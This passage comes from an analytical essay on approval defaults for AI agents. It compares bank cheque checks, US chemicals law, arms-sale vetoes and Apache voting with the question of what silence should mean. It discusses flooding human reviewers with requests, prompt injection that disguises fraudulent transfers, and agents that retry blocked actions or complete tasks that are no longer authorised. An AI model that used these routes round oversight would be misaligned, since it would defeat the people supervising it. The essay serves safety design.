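Research on defaults therefore helps predict that many people won't act. It provides much less evidence about how carefully people inspect a request once they open it, or which default leads to better inspection.

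### When a yes becomes a reflex

The most serious argument against requiring a yes is that people learn to give it automatically. The system then looks safer than it is, because the log shows a named person approving every action, even when that person didn't really review it. If the Friday email goes wrong under default-proceed, the log at least shows that nobody answered.

There is good evidence that this happens. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap and others in which operators accepted or rejected plans from simulated combat drones. The operators began "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones attacked more non-targets. The testers who approved dangerous commands from a coding agent behaved in much the same way.

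A reviewer who says yes without reading would probably also let the veto period expire without reading, so a veto doesn't fix the habit. The objection holds only if asking for a yes makes people *less* careful than offering them a veto. None of these experiments shows that, and the 2002 drone experiment suggests the opposite.

Suppose, however, that it is true. Let reviewers look at the same share *a* of actions under both designs, but let them catch a larger share of the harmful ones under default-proceed. Write *d*ₚ for that share under default-proceed and *d*꜀ for the share under default-cancel. Default-proceed stops *a* × *d*ₚ of the harmful actions. Default-cancel stops 1 − *a* + *a* × *d*꜀. Setting the two equal gives the loss of care that would wipe out default-cancel's advantage:

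*d*ₚ − *d*꜀ = (1 − *a*) / *a*

| Share of actions that someone looks at | Fall in detection that makes the two designs equal |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5 percentage points |
| 90% | 11 points |
| 80% | 25 points |
| 67% | 50 points |
| 50% or less | No fall can make default-cancel worse |

For example, if reviewers look at 80 of every 100 harmful actions held and catch 60 percent of those under default-proceed, they stop 48. Under default-cancel, the 20 unreviewed actions are cancelled automatically, so reviewers need to catch only 35 percent of the 80 to bring the total to 48.

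The last row follows from two limits. If people review half the actions, default-proceed can stop at most half of the harmful ones, even with perfect reviewers, while default-cancel stops at least half, even if the reviewers approve everything they see.

The objection is strong for a team that looks at nearly everything. If requiring a yes caused a fall of 12 percentage points, about the gap between early and late prompts among Anthropic's testers, it would erase the benefit for any team that looks at more than about 89 percent of its queue. Such a team gains little from default-cancel anyway, and might do better to send reviewers fewer requests or show them more clearly what each action will do.

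The objection barely applies to a queue that nobody watches at night. No one is there to click yes by reflex, so the harmful action expires even if the daytime reviewers have become careless.

The two cases can overlap if people start opening the queue only to clear blocked work, as in the earlier comparison where default-cancel did worse. Reflexive approval does the most damage when it spreads to actions nobody would otherwise have opened, so a manager who introduces a required yes should be wary if unanswered requests disappear but refusals don't rise.

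## What happened where institutions fixed the meaning of silence?

Banks, regulators, legislatures and software projects had to decide what an unanswered request means long before AI agents existed. Their records aren't experiments, because nobody put the same requests through both rules. But in June 2016, US chemicals law switched from letting unanswered requests proceed to requiring approval, and the regulator's counts from before and after the change show how requiring approval can affect a busy office.

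| Case | What waits | For how long | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive pay | Cheques that don't match the company's list | Hours | Many banks return the cheque |
| Reverse positive pay | Every cheque, or every cheque above a set amount | Hours | The bank pays the cheque |
| US chemicals before 2016 | New chemicals | 90 days | The company may start production |
| US chemicals since 2016 | New chemicals | 90 days on paper | The company keeps waiting |
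| US arms sales | Large sales to other countries | 15 or 30 days | The sale can go ahead |
| Apache, ordinary changes | Proposed changes | Usually 72 hours | The change goes in |
| Apache, releases | New versions of a program | Usually at least 72 hours | No release |

### Cheques that don't match the list

A thief who gets hold of a company's cheque can alter the amount or print copies. *Positive pay* is a bank service meant to catch this. The company uploads details of the cheques it writes, and the bank compares them with the cheques presented for payment. If a cheque doesn't match, the bank lists it as an "exception" and asks the company whether to pay it or return it unpaid.

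HBT Bank's *Decisioning Positive Pay Exceptions* tells customers to expect an email at about 5 a.m. and to decide by noon, after which nobody can change the decision. The default is "return", so if a company's only authorised employee is on holiday, every exception goes back unpaid.

*Reverse positive pay* works without a list. Under NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures*, every cheque the company has written appears online as an exception. The company can review them from 8:30 a.m. to noon, and the bank pays any cheque left unanswered. Chase offers both services. According to its *Fraud protection services* page, it returns unanswered exceptions under positive pay but pays them under reverse positive pay.

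Suppose 400 of a company's cheques reach the bank on the same day and two are forged. If the list is accurate, positive pay holds only the two forgeries and perhaps a few genuine cheques that somebody entered wrongly. If the company misses the cutoff, a default of "return" sends back only the held cheques. Reverse positive pay holds all 400, so the same default would bounce 398 genuine cheques to stop two forged ones.

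The earlier example of 10,000 agent actions had the same problem, because the system held everything. Positive pay avoids it by removing most genuine cheques before anyone has to answer.

Chase lets customers shorten the reverse list by setting an amount and reviewing only cheques at or above it. The drawback is that nobody reviews forged cheques below that amount.

When a customer doesn't answer, one bank, CBNA, cancels some payments and lets others proceed. According to its *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, it returns cheques and ACH debits, which are electronic transfers out of a US bank account, but accepts ACH credits, which are transfers in. CBNA returns debits "for security purposes" and gives no reason for accepting credits. A likely reason is that an unexpected payment into the account seldom hurts the customer, who can send it back, whereas stolen money may be impossible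 to recover.

Not every bank returns unanswered exceptions. In the sample data for U.S. Bank's *Mobile SinglePoint Demo*, a cheque for $9,875.21 is flagged as a duplicate but will be paid by default. The fictional user marks it as fraud at 1:45 p.m., 15 minutes before the deadline. A response after 2:00 would have been too late. A company that switches banks and assumes unanswered exceptions are always returned could make an expensive mistake.

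None of these banks' instructions include figures for how many exceptions expire or how many of those turn out to be forged. The instructions are good evidence of which defaults banks choose, but not of how well those defaults work.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that under the original rule the company could begin production 90 days later unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted against it. If EPA did nothing in that time, production could proceed by default.

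Congress changed the rule on 22 June 2016. A company now has to wait until EPA makes a finding on the chemical's risk and takes whatever action the finding requires. The law still gives EPA 90 days, but if EPA misses that deadline, the company can't start production and its notice doesn't lapse. The new rule is therefore an indefinite hold rather than default-cancel.

Before the change, EPA made a formal risk determination for about 20 percent of new chemicals, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. It "dropped" the other 80 percent from further review and allowed them onto the market.

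Freedhoff (2026), in *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*, told a Senate committee that EPA had taken a quick look at some of those 80 percent and felt confident that the chemicals were safe. For others, it didn't know enough to be sure, and the 90 days ran out before it could do anything. Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran EPA's chemicals office. The testimony doesn't give the size of each group, and the old rule didn't require EPA to record the difference. The log has the same gap when the marketing manager reads the Friday email and doesn't answer.

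A count of EPA's actions gives a figure below 20 percent. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 40,151 full notices since 1979. EPA issued 1,729 consent orders, in which the company accepts conditions, and 1,557 rules on new uses after reviews that produced no order. Companies withdrew another 2,082 notices when EPA was about to act. Together these come to about 13 for every 100 notices. The rate was closer to 35 per 100 in fiscal years 2013 to 2015, although some of the rules issued in those years may have concerned older notices.

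The old default also had less effect on the most worrying chemicals than the rule alone suggests, because companies could agree to suspend the review period. When the law changed, EPA had about 200 chemicals in its review process that it had already decided "may present an unreasonable risk" (EPA, 2016). The companies had voluntarily suspended the review period for all of them, presumably because they preferred negotiating conditions to having EPA restrict the chemical outright. A reviewer who has noticed a problem and has the power to act can often get more time even under default-proceed. The suspensions gave no protection against chemicals that EPA hadn't examined closely enough to worry about.

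### What the required finding did to the queue

After 2016, EPA seldom finished its reviews on time. GAO looked at reviews of full notices completed from 2017 to May 2022. In most years EPA completed fewer than 10 percent within 90 days, and in the best year it completed 14 percent. Between 53 and 90 percent took more than 180 days, depending on the year. One in ten of the notices that arrived in 2018 was still under review in May 2022.

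EPA doesn't consider most of these deadlines missed, because companies almost always agreed to suspend the clock. Under the old rule, a company that suspended it gave up the right to start production on day 91. A company has no such right under the new rule, so its agreement is weak evidence that it was content to wait.

*Pace and outcomes of EPA new chemical reviews*, a post by the environmental group EDF, reports that the first backlog after the change fell from 300 cases to below 150 within months. The decline didn't last. By its own count, EPA received 666 valid notices from fiscal year 2021 to 2023 and completed 476. On 1 April 2025 it had 427 open, although 136 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. An undated tracker by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's lobby group, counts 453 open reviews, of which 416 had passed 90 days and 307 had passed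 a year.

EPA estimates that its workload increased about fivefold when Congress required it to make a finding on every notice, while its funding for the programme stayed roughly level for six years. GAO notes that the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors in June 2022. EPA received 513 notices and exemption requests that fiscal year, or about one per assessor per working day. Contractors drafted parts of the assessments, but two people still could not have reviewed that many chemicals carefully.

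GAO also blames poor workforce planning for the delays. Companies cause some of the delay too. When a company sends missing information late, EPA often has to redo its assessment, which can add months. An environmental group told GAO that more complete notices would reduce the delays, and that speed is the wrong measure for a safety review.

The required finding mostly produced conditions rather than refusals. EPA completed 2,267 notices between the change in the law and 1 April 2025:

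| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |
| Not allowed until the company supplies more data, or prohibited | 23 | 1% |

A court later threw out nine of the 23. Under the old law, EPA had issued consent orders for about 4 percent of notices. The rise to 44 percent suggests that many companies had previously started production without limits that EPA would now impose. It doesn't prove that EPA found ten times as much danger because, as EDF points out, the new law requires an order whenever EPA lacks the information to evaluate a chemical.

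Delay has its own risks. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review can prolong people's exposure to the older ones. JD Supra's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Legislation to Modernize TSCA* reports testimony from a company with nine notices pending since 2020 and 2021, including one for a biodegradable substance. A witness from a chemistry council said 70 percent of the council's members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States because of the delays.

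Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* tried to measure the effect on production. Among notices filed in fiscal year 2014, 47 percent of those completed before the law changed had led to production by May 2018, compared with 33 percent of those that EPA had to review again under the new law. The comparison probably exaggerates the law's effect, because notices still open in mid-2016 had already taken well over a year and so were likely to be harder cases.

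Some companies seem to have avoided the queue. Full notices fell from 589 in fiscal year 2015 to 167 in 2024, while the lighter exemption track, meant mainly for chemicals made in small amounts, grew from about 40 to 56 percent of submissions. This shift resembles Claude Code users switching off permission prompts when they tire of them, though new fees and changes in the industry may explain part of it.

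The benefit is harder to measure than the delay. Freedhoff argues that the country might have avoided some of its contaminated sites and polluted drinking water if the 2016 rule had applied all along. That is plausible, but none of these counts measures how much harm the rule has prevented.

That imbalance has political effects. Manufacturing Dive reports that chemical trade groups have turned against the 2016 law and now want Congress to change it. A Senate draft from early 2026 would set new time limits for reviews. Freedhoff warned that the draft left unclear whether a chemical could go on sale when the time ran out, as it could under the old default. After the November elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that Congress might still renew EPA's fees before the session ended but would probably leave the substance of the law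 alone.

### Arms sales that Congress can stop

US law lets the president sell weapons abroad unless Congress passes a measure disapproving the sale. The administration must formally notify Congress 30 calendar days before concluding a large government-to-government sale. As of 2019, this applied to major equipment worth at least $14 million and to other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million (USNI News, *Report to Congress on Foreign Arms Sales*, 2019). The period is 15 days for licences for commercial sales to NATO members and a few other close allies (Kerr, *Arms Sales*, 2024).

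Congress created this check in 1974 because members worried about the rapid growth of arms sales. At first, a majority in each house could block a sale without the president's agreement. In 1986, three years after the Supreme Court ruled against vetoes that bypass the president, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature. A president who has proposed a sale is unlikely to sign a resolution against it, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override the president's veto. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can protect the sale by voting against the override.

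The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 298 resolutions of disapproval that members of Congress introduced between 1974 and December 2024. Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. It came closest in 1985, when a joint resolution about weapons for Jordan became law and led President Reagan to postpone the sale until at least early 1986.

The 298 resolutions cover fewer than 298 disputed sales, because some were about the same sale. In spring 1976, for example, House members introduced six within two weeks about the same C-130 aircraft for Egypt. Most resolutions made no progress, and of the 171 of the older, easier kind, only three left committee.

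The 1986 change doesn't explain the whole record, because the easier veto before it didn't stop a sale either. In 1981, the House voted 301 to 111 against selling surveillance aircraft and missiles to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate rejected the resolution 52 to 48, so the sale went ahead. Even so, the present rule shows that a veto may be worth little when using it takes two-thirds of both the House and the Senate. Similarly, an agent's owner has little practical power to veto an action if they must find an administrator, open a ticket and explain the objection before 18:55.

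The formal record may miss the objections that matter most. By custom, administrations consult senior members of the foreign affairs committees before sending the formal notice. A member who objects at that stage may get a sale changed or delayed, and an administration might not propose a sale it expects members to oppose. The Congressional Research Service counted resolutions, so its list wouldn't include a sale abandoned after a private conversation. We therefore can't tell from the lack of blocked sales whether the veto is useless or works before the formal notice.

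If most of the review happens in the informal stage, the 30-day notice period mainly gives the public and other members of Congress time to react. Congress can also pass a law to stop or change a sale at any time until delivery, as Kerr notes. It can therefore act after the notice period ends, provided someone is still following the sale.

### Silence on an Apache mailing list

The Apache Software Foundation supports many open-source programs, which volunteers around the world write and maintain. Its members need a way to make decisions without a meeting, and they use different rules for different decisions.

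For ordinary matters they use *lazy consensus*, which the Apache Software Foundation summarises as "silence gives assent". A developer might email the project's list to say that a patch fixes a certain bug and will be applied if nobody objects within 72 hours. This is the usual wait, and it gives people in any time zone a chance to see the message.

A release, by contrast, needs at least three yes votes from members of the project's management committee, and more yes votes than no votes. Nobody counts as a yes without voting, including the person preparing the release. If only two members vote, the release isn't approved, no matter how many others were content with it.

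bimargulies (2010), in *How Apache Projects Use Consensus*, gives the reason for the split. Projects use lazy consensus for routine decisions that they can reverse, and votes for important ones that are hard to reverse. A developer can back a bad patch out of the shared code the next day. Once thousands of people have downloaded a release, nobody can take it off their computers. Some projects don't wait at all for routine changes. Developers put them in and remove them if someone complains.

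Objecting has to be practical but not too easy. In a vote on a code change, one qualified member can veto the change, and nobody can overrule the veto, but it only counts if the member gives a technical justification. Under the current voting rules, a single member can't veto a release, although the 2010 post describes one no vote as enough to block it. Requiring a justification might discourage the hesitant reviewers described earlier, who have doubts but no proof.

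Apache also defines a yes vote. In projects that review code before merging it, voting yes on a patch implies that the voter has personally tested it and found it good, and lazy consensus isn't available for code changes. A member who votes yes without testing the patch is in effect making a false statement to colleagues. Clicking "approve" on an agent's permission prompt doesn't imply that the user has done any comparable check.

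Silence on a busy mailing list is better evidence than silence from one person. Suppose a patch has a flaw, and each of 20 subscribers independently has a 10 percent chance of noticing it and objecting within 72 hours. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single reader. The real figure is probably lower than 88 percent, because subscribers may each assume that somebody else has read the patch, and they may all miss the same subtle error.

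Neither the foundation's rules nor the 2010 post reports how often silently accepted changes later caused trouble. Apache's long use of the rule suggests that volunteers find it workable, but doesn't show that it catches mistakes.

### What the four cases share

Each institution had to weigh the risk of wrongly treating silence as a yes against the risk of wrongly treating it as a no. Any threshold for requiring explicit release depends on the same comparison. Four features of the cases affect that choice.

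A returned cheque causes embarrassment and perhaps a late fee, but the company can write another. Apache can undo a patch but not a release. The old chemicals rule looks weakest on reversibility, because when the regulator said nothing, it allowed the release of substances that nobody could remove from rivers or workers' bodies. Arms sales fall in between, since Congress can still stop a sale until delivery.

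The party that fails to answer doesn't always bear the consequences. A company that ignores its exceptions usually suffers for it, whether the bank pays a forged cheque or returns a genuine one, so it has good reason to review them. When EPA ran out of time under the old rule, the people exposed to the chemical bore the risk, while under the new rule much of the burden of EPA's delay falls on companies and their customers. EPA didn't bear the consequences directly under either rule, and those who did had to complain to Congress. If the Friday email goes out with a mistake, the marketing manager gets some of the blame, but 4,000 customers have to deal with the message.

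The held items also differ in how suspicious they are. A positive pay exception has failed a comparison with the company's own records, while a new chemical is held because it is new and an arms sale because it is large. The last two filters pick out items where a mistake would do serious harm, whether or not a mistake is likely. Many rules for agents do the same. Microsoft's tutorial holds every transfer of funds because transfers matter, though most are probably legitimate. The banks' practice of returning unanswered exceptions therefore supports cancelling an unanswered transfer to an account the company has never paid before, but it is weaker support for cancelling unanswered transfers in general.

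Changing what silence means does little to help reviewers who lack time or staff. Before 2016, a chemical could reach the market unassessed if EPA ran short of time, whereas afterwards the same shortage kept chemicals in a queue. The delay may well be better for public health, but Congress changed the effect of having too few assessors without fixing the shortage. A company that makes its agent wait for approval without giving anyone time to review its requests can also expect a backlog, followed by pressure to restore the old default.

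### Where the likeness to agents breaks down

Positive pay depends on a list made before the cheque arrived, and most agent actions have nothing like it. The marketing manager has no separate record of what the Friday email should say or who should get it. If the agent writes both the email and the summary the manager checks it against, the two may agree and both be wrong. Positive pay is a better fit for an agent that pays invoices, because the agent can compare each payment with a purchase order a person approved earlier.

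The institutions also work more slowly than agent systems and handle far fewer requests. EPA had 90 days for each full notice and received a few hundred a year, and it still fell behind. Microsoft's tutorial gives a reviewer 300 seconds, and one agent can prepare a few hundred actions in an afternoon. But most agent actions are much easier to judge than a chemical's effect on human health, so a reviewer might clear a backlog of file edits in minutes.

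Each of these institutions places some burden on whoever makes a proposal. A chemical company pays a fee and prepares a technical file, and an Apache developer risks their reputation by posting careless patches. These burdens limit the number of requests and discourage bad ones. An agent can produce another request with almost no effort, and if it resubmits a refused action in slightly different words, the reviewer has to read it again. This is especially risky under default-proceed, because the action goes ahead if the reviewer overlooks even one version.

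Finally, the reviewers in these cases know that they are reviewers. The clerk expects exceptions every weekday morning, and Congress receives a formal notice. Many people who run agents never agreed to that role. They started a task and went to lunch, and the agent's request arrived while they were out. A bank that tells a customer to log in by noon can reasonably attach a meaning to the customer's silence. A supplier has less justification for doing so when the user doesn't know there is a deadline, as with the countdown that Claude Code hid for its first 40 seconds.

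## What does cancelling cost, and how should an expired action be handled?

Default-cancel stops every action that nobody approved, so it blocks useful work along with harmful actions. In the earlier example with a one-hour window, it dropped about 7,700 of 9,900 harmless actions. Some losses are much larger than this count reflects, because later steps depend on the dropped action or because the action would have prevented harm.

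### Long jobs and half-finished ones

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 in its *sandbox*, a restricted area where it may work without asking. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user if they had required manual approval.

At that rate, a job of 200 actions includes about 14 held ones. Even if the owner answers 95 percent of requests in time, only about 49 percent of such jobs (0.95¹⁴) would finish without losing a step. In practice expiries probably cluster, because an owner who misses one request at lunch will miss the next one too. More jobs would then keep every step, but the others would lose several.

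Trębacz and colleagues write that waiting for approval often makes long background sessions impossible, and that many requests are for mundane network calls or simple scripts. They were introducing an automated reviewer meant to solve this problem, so they had reason to stress the problem.

A held action doesn't have to stop the agent's other work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the agent receives an identifier for the pending request and can work on other tasks until someone answers. This helps when the parts of a job are independent. The marketing agent can draft next week's newsletter while the Friday email is held, but it can't analyse replies to that email until it is sent.

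Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose the agent cuts prices on the website at 17:50 and prepares the email announcing the sale at 17:55. If the email is cancelled because nobody reviews it, the shop sells at a discount all weekend to people who would have paid full price, and hardly anyone else knows about the sale.

### When the cancelled action was the safe one

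Default-cancel is safe only when doing nothing is harmless. Cancelling an insurance payment due at midnight may leave the company uninsured, and cancelling a security fix leaves the hole open. Intruders release most ransomware outside business hours, so an agent may well detect a stolen account at 2 a.m. and prepare to lock it. If nobody reviews the request within a one-hour window, it is cancelled at 3 a.m. and the intruder keeps the account until morning.

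One remedy is to let protective actions proceed, with a rule outside the model deciding which actions qualify. This is safer than letting the agent decide, because an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can describe a fraudulent transfer as an overdue bill. The rule might allow a payment only if the supplier, account and amount match a purchase order that a person approved earlier. Even real protective actions can be abused, since locking an account also locks out its rightful owner.

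Nobody seems to have counted how often agent actions that expired without review would have prevented harm. The argument for letting such actions proceed is strong for some, such as the insurance payment, but it gives little reason to send marketing emails that nobody has reviewed.

### Filling the queue on purpose

Default-cancel also lets an outsider block work without breaking into anything. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists attacks on the people and systems that supervise AI, including flooding the oversight system with requests, crashing it, and cutting the reviewers' network connection so that they can't intervene.

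Suppose a reviewer can judge 60 requests an hour and the agent normally makes 50. An attacker sends the company hundreds of emails that lead the agent to make 550 more. The reviewer can then judge only 60 of 600, or 10 percent. If the added requests look like ordinary work, about 45 of the 50 legitimate actions lapse under default-cancel. Under default-proceed those 45 would run, but so would about 90 percent of any harmful actions among the added requests. Blocked work is at least easier to notice than harmful actions that have run.

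Limits on requests make flooding attacks less effective but don't stop them. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested attacks that flooded a simulated approver with requests to get one approved by mistake. Without limits, the attack always succeeded. With rate limits, a maximum of one pending request, and a lockout after refusals, it succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time for most designs.

The same limits can make it easier to block work. If only one request can be pending and each waits an hour, a single junk request blocks all others for that hour. With a separate limit for each source, requests triggered by strangers' emails couldn't use up the places meant for tasks the owner started.

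*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Pausing an agent before it prepares an action also avoids setting a review deadline that nobody can meet.

### Users who switch the checks off

Users may turn off or weaken a safeguard that blocks too much work. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Many other users keep the checks but write rules that exempt most actions from them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.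 The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

OpenAI saw the same habits. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits, and a "sizable minority" inside the company allow every command that begins with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without restrictions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* explains that some people accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

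These figures show that frequent prompts drive people away, but they don't measure how much expired actions add to this effect. Claude Code briefly had a timer on its questions but has none on its permission prompts, so its users were avoiding interruptions rather than expired actions.

We can still calculate how much switching off of the check would erase default-cancel's advantage. Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that arise where someone has turned the check off. Default-cancel then stops a share (1 − *s*)(1 − *a* + *ad*) of harmful actions, where *a* is again attendance and *d* detection. To favour default-proceed, assume that nobody would turn the check off under it.

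In the example with 22 percent attendance, default-cancel stopped 81 of 100 harmful actions and default-proceed stopped 3, so the two would be equal only if *s* reached 96 percent. With 95 percent attendance, they stopped 18 and 13, and would be equal if *s* reached 28 percent. A team that reads nearly all its requests could therefore lose the entire advantage of default-cancel if the policy annoyed a little over a quarter of its users into bypassing it. Where most requests go unread, default-cancel stops more harmful actions even if many users bypass it.

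Removing every check is rarely the better choice, even when reviewers are tired. *Approve What, Exactly?* also simulated sessions in which each prompt made reviewers more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Attacks succeeded in 35 percent of sessions when the system required approval for every action and 62 percent when it required none. The simulation used an assumed rate of fatigue, so the gap could be larger or smaller with real people.

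### Telling the agent that nobody answered

Many of these costs depend on what the system does just after 18:55. It should close the request and tell the agent that the email was not sent and that nobody approved or refused it. Cursor instead told its agent that the user had deliberately skipped questions that had simply gone unanswered.

Other systems treat expiry as a refusal. Müller's *Human-in-the-Loop AI Agents* (2026) describes connic, a commercial agent platform where requests expire after an hour by default and the run then fails with a timeout error. Customers can instead let the run continue, with the agent treating the timeout as a rejection. *Right to History* (2026), a design for keeping verifiable records of agents' actions, also treats a timeout as a rejection.

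Treating an expired approval request as a rejection correctly keeps the email unsent. But if the system tells the agent that its owner rejected the email, the agent may rewrite a good offer or call off the sale. If the system reports that nobody answered, the agent can leave the plan alone and wait for the owner to return.

A *harness* is the program that runs a model's tools and asks for permission. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends that every refusal message identify its source, such as a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask, and state that the action was not performed. A bare "denied" encourages the agent to retry or look for workarounds. The recommendation comes from a catalogue based mainly on one desktop harness that Joshi built, but Codex follows a similar rule. When its automated reviewer times out, Codex reports this separately from a denial and tells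 the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

A message that says only "timed out" is ambiguous, because a tool can also time out after approval. If the mail server stops responding while it sends the Friday email, nobody knows whether the customers received it. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studies this problem, in which retrying may repeat the action and not retrying may leave the task unfinished. When an approval expires, there is no such doubt, so the message should state that the action did not run.

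Joshi would replace the time limit with a check for whether anyone is there. If a person started the agent's current work, a request waits indefinitely, perhaps with one reminder. If a schedule or another agent started it, the harness immediately refuses anything that needs approval. An agent running a nightly job can then plan around the missing permission right away instead of an hour later. The drawback is that an owner who would have answered from a phone never gets the chance.

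### Stopping repeat requests

Agents often repeat a blocked request. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested rules that block agents' tool calls. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, about 1.9 attempts each. When told what was missing, it made 144 calls for 104 actions, or 1.4 each. Across all models, explanations raised the share of blocked actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. When a rule blocks an action, the explanation can often name a step that would satisfy the rule, such as looking up the customer first, but after an expiry there is usually nothing for the agent to fix.

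Resubmitting an expired action is especially damaging under default-cancel. In the one-hour example, a harmful action had about a 19 percent chance of running, because someone had to see it and approve it. If the agent resubmits it after every expiry for ten hours, stopping only when someone refuses, the one-hour window in effect becomes a ten-hour one, and the chance rises to 79 percent.

OpenAI tells Codex not to use a workaround to achieve an outcome that was denied. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. Codex also ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's automated reviewer gives a similar instruction and escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

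Anthropic has a good reason not to end a session at the first block. Its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, so if each false alarm ended the session, about 55 percent of sessions with 200 such actions would end early. An expired request shouldn't normally end a whole job either. But several expiries in a row suggest that nobody is reviewing requests, and the agent should then stop preparing actions that need approval.

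Instructions alone may not prevent repeats, so the system needs to recognise them. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer that converts every proposed action into a standard form before evaluating it. Two requests to deploy the same program get the same identifier even if one uses the word "deploy" and the other "release". A system could use such identifiers to detect when an agent resubmits an expired action. It would still miss an agent that split the 4,000 recipients into five groups of 800 to stay below a limit of 1,000 per message. Detecting that requires a limit on the total number of recipients.

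### Answers that arrive late

Suppose the owner sees the notification at 19:10 and taps "approve". In Joshi's harness, answering a request has no effect once the system has withdrawn it. Müller reports that connic likewise rejects late responses when an agent has asked for information, such as a login code. Discarding a late answer is safe only if the screen shows the owner that it came too late. Otherwise the owner may believe that the email went out.

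Codex has a more helpful procedure for actions that its automated reviewer has denied. The user can pick a recent denial and approve one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer then examines again. An expired request could work the same way, so that a yes at 19:10 opens a new request instead of reviving the old one. A late no is also useful, because it gives the agent a real refusal and a reason not to ask again.

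If the owner taps "approve" just as the request expires, the system must still settle the action only once. Faramesh records each final decision in one indivisible step. Fatmi sent it a million duplicate requests from 64 workers at once, and none ran twice. He tested a prototype on one workstation, so the result is stronger evidence for the logic than for its performance across many machines.

### Approvals that no longer fit

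An approval can fail because the action has changed or because the circumstances have changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product carried out something the approval didn't cover, such as a command with arguments that the prompt hadn't shown. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting the approved script.

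OpenClaw, which accounts for 13 of the 17, now deals with the first problem by tying the approval to what the owner saw. It records the command, the folder, the session that made the request and, where it can, the program's location. If the agent edits the request after submitting it, OpenClaw rejects the run as a mismatch. If a script tied to the approval changes before execution, the run fails. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to check, it doesn't offer an approved run.

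None of this stops an action that is unchanged but out of date. Faramesh, Fatmi's design, records an approval as one more fact, then checks the action again under the current rules and circumstances before authorising it. If the company banned promotional email at 18:10, an approval at 18:20 wouldn't send it. If the system can't complete the check, it denies the action. The design catches an outdated sale only if some rule or record contains the sale's end date.

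If the system judged the email again, the same rule would hold it again. *Right to History* solves this by marking the action as approved when it goes back through the checks. The mark switches off only the hold rule, so the system still checks whether the agent has permission. A second mark prevents the system from charging twice for the same action.

Not every change should void an approval. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a check for any change from a check of the facts that matter. If a customer on the mailing list updates a phone number, the email can still go out, but if the customer unsubscribes, it can't go to that person. A system that cancels after any edit to the list would stop the email even when only a phone number had changed, adding to the number of harmless actions that lapse.

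How quickly approvals become invalid depends on the setting. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) replayed decisions in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of correct approvals were no longer valid eight steps later. A step represents a different length of time in each system, so the figures can't be converted into hours.

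Shraga and colleagues estimate how long an approval will last by dividing a quantity's distance from a limit by how fast it has recently been changing. If a shop has 900 units in stock, needs 500 to honour its offer and sells 100 an hour, an approval to send the offer is good for about four hours. With this method, the share of approvals that went stale fell to between 0 and 1.8 percent. But the method can fail when conditions change suddenly, and a stricter limit may discard approvals that would have stayed valid.

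Telling the agent when something changes helps, but it isn't enough. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks where permission or some other condition changed partway through. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks in ways that were no longer authorised, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so once and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 15 times even with a notice, usually because it had issued the final command before the notice could arrive. The service that carries out the action should therefore make the last check. LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands toolkit, both used to build agents, ran approved actions without rechecking permission or outside conditions.

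An approval should also cover only one attempt, because a retry can differ from what the person approved. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking failed because of a data-format error, and the agent silently tried again. The system blocked the second attempt, and the agent passed the case to a person. The block inconvenienced a customer who wanted the flight.

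### Earlier steps and the owner's notice

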